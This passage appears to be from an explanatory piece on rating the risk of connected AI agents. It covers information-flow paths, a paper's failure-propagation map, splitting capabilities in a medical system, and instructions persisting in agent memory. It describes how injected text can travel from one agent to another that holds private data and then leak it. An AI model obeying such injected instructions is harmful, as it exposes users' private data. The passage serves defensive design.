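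Merging everything would soon put most connected agents in the top tier, so the company also needs to check which way information flows. The trifecta requires an attacker's text to reach an agent with private data, and the data to then reach an agent that can send it out. Meta describes the same path and advises designers to interrupt it. If the newsletter agent can send subscriber numbers to the staff-records agent but gets nothing back, it can't leak the records.

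*Recursive Governance* includes a map of this kind, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. In its simulated bank, a failed test at the trade-execution agent blocks the six agents downstream. However, the map carries only information about failures. An agent's score rises by 15 points for each failed agent upstream and by 5 for each blocked one, so two agents that pass their own tests add nothing to each other's scores. Such agents can still cause harm together, as the paper notes. A company could also use the map to carry information about capabilities.

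Splitting capabilities between agents can also be a good defence. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compares two designs for a medical system. In one, a single agent handles patient, hospital and X-ray data, so one successful prompt injection could expose all of it. In the other, each agent gets only the data and tools for its own task, and the agent that finds similar X-rays can't see patients' personal details. But using several agents isn't enough if one can still reach the services that hold patient data, because an attacker can go through that agent. A company should therefore lower a split system's tier only after checking what each agent can reach through the others.

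The same problem can arise within one agent over time. Meta's rule applies to a single session and allows an agent to start again with an empty context. But if the agent keeps long-term memory, an instruction it saved while reading strangers' mail in the morning may still be there when it handles private data in the afternoon. The company should rate those sessions together, as if they were two connected agents.
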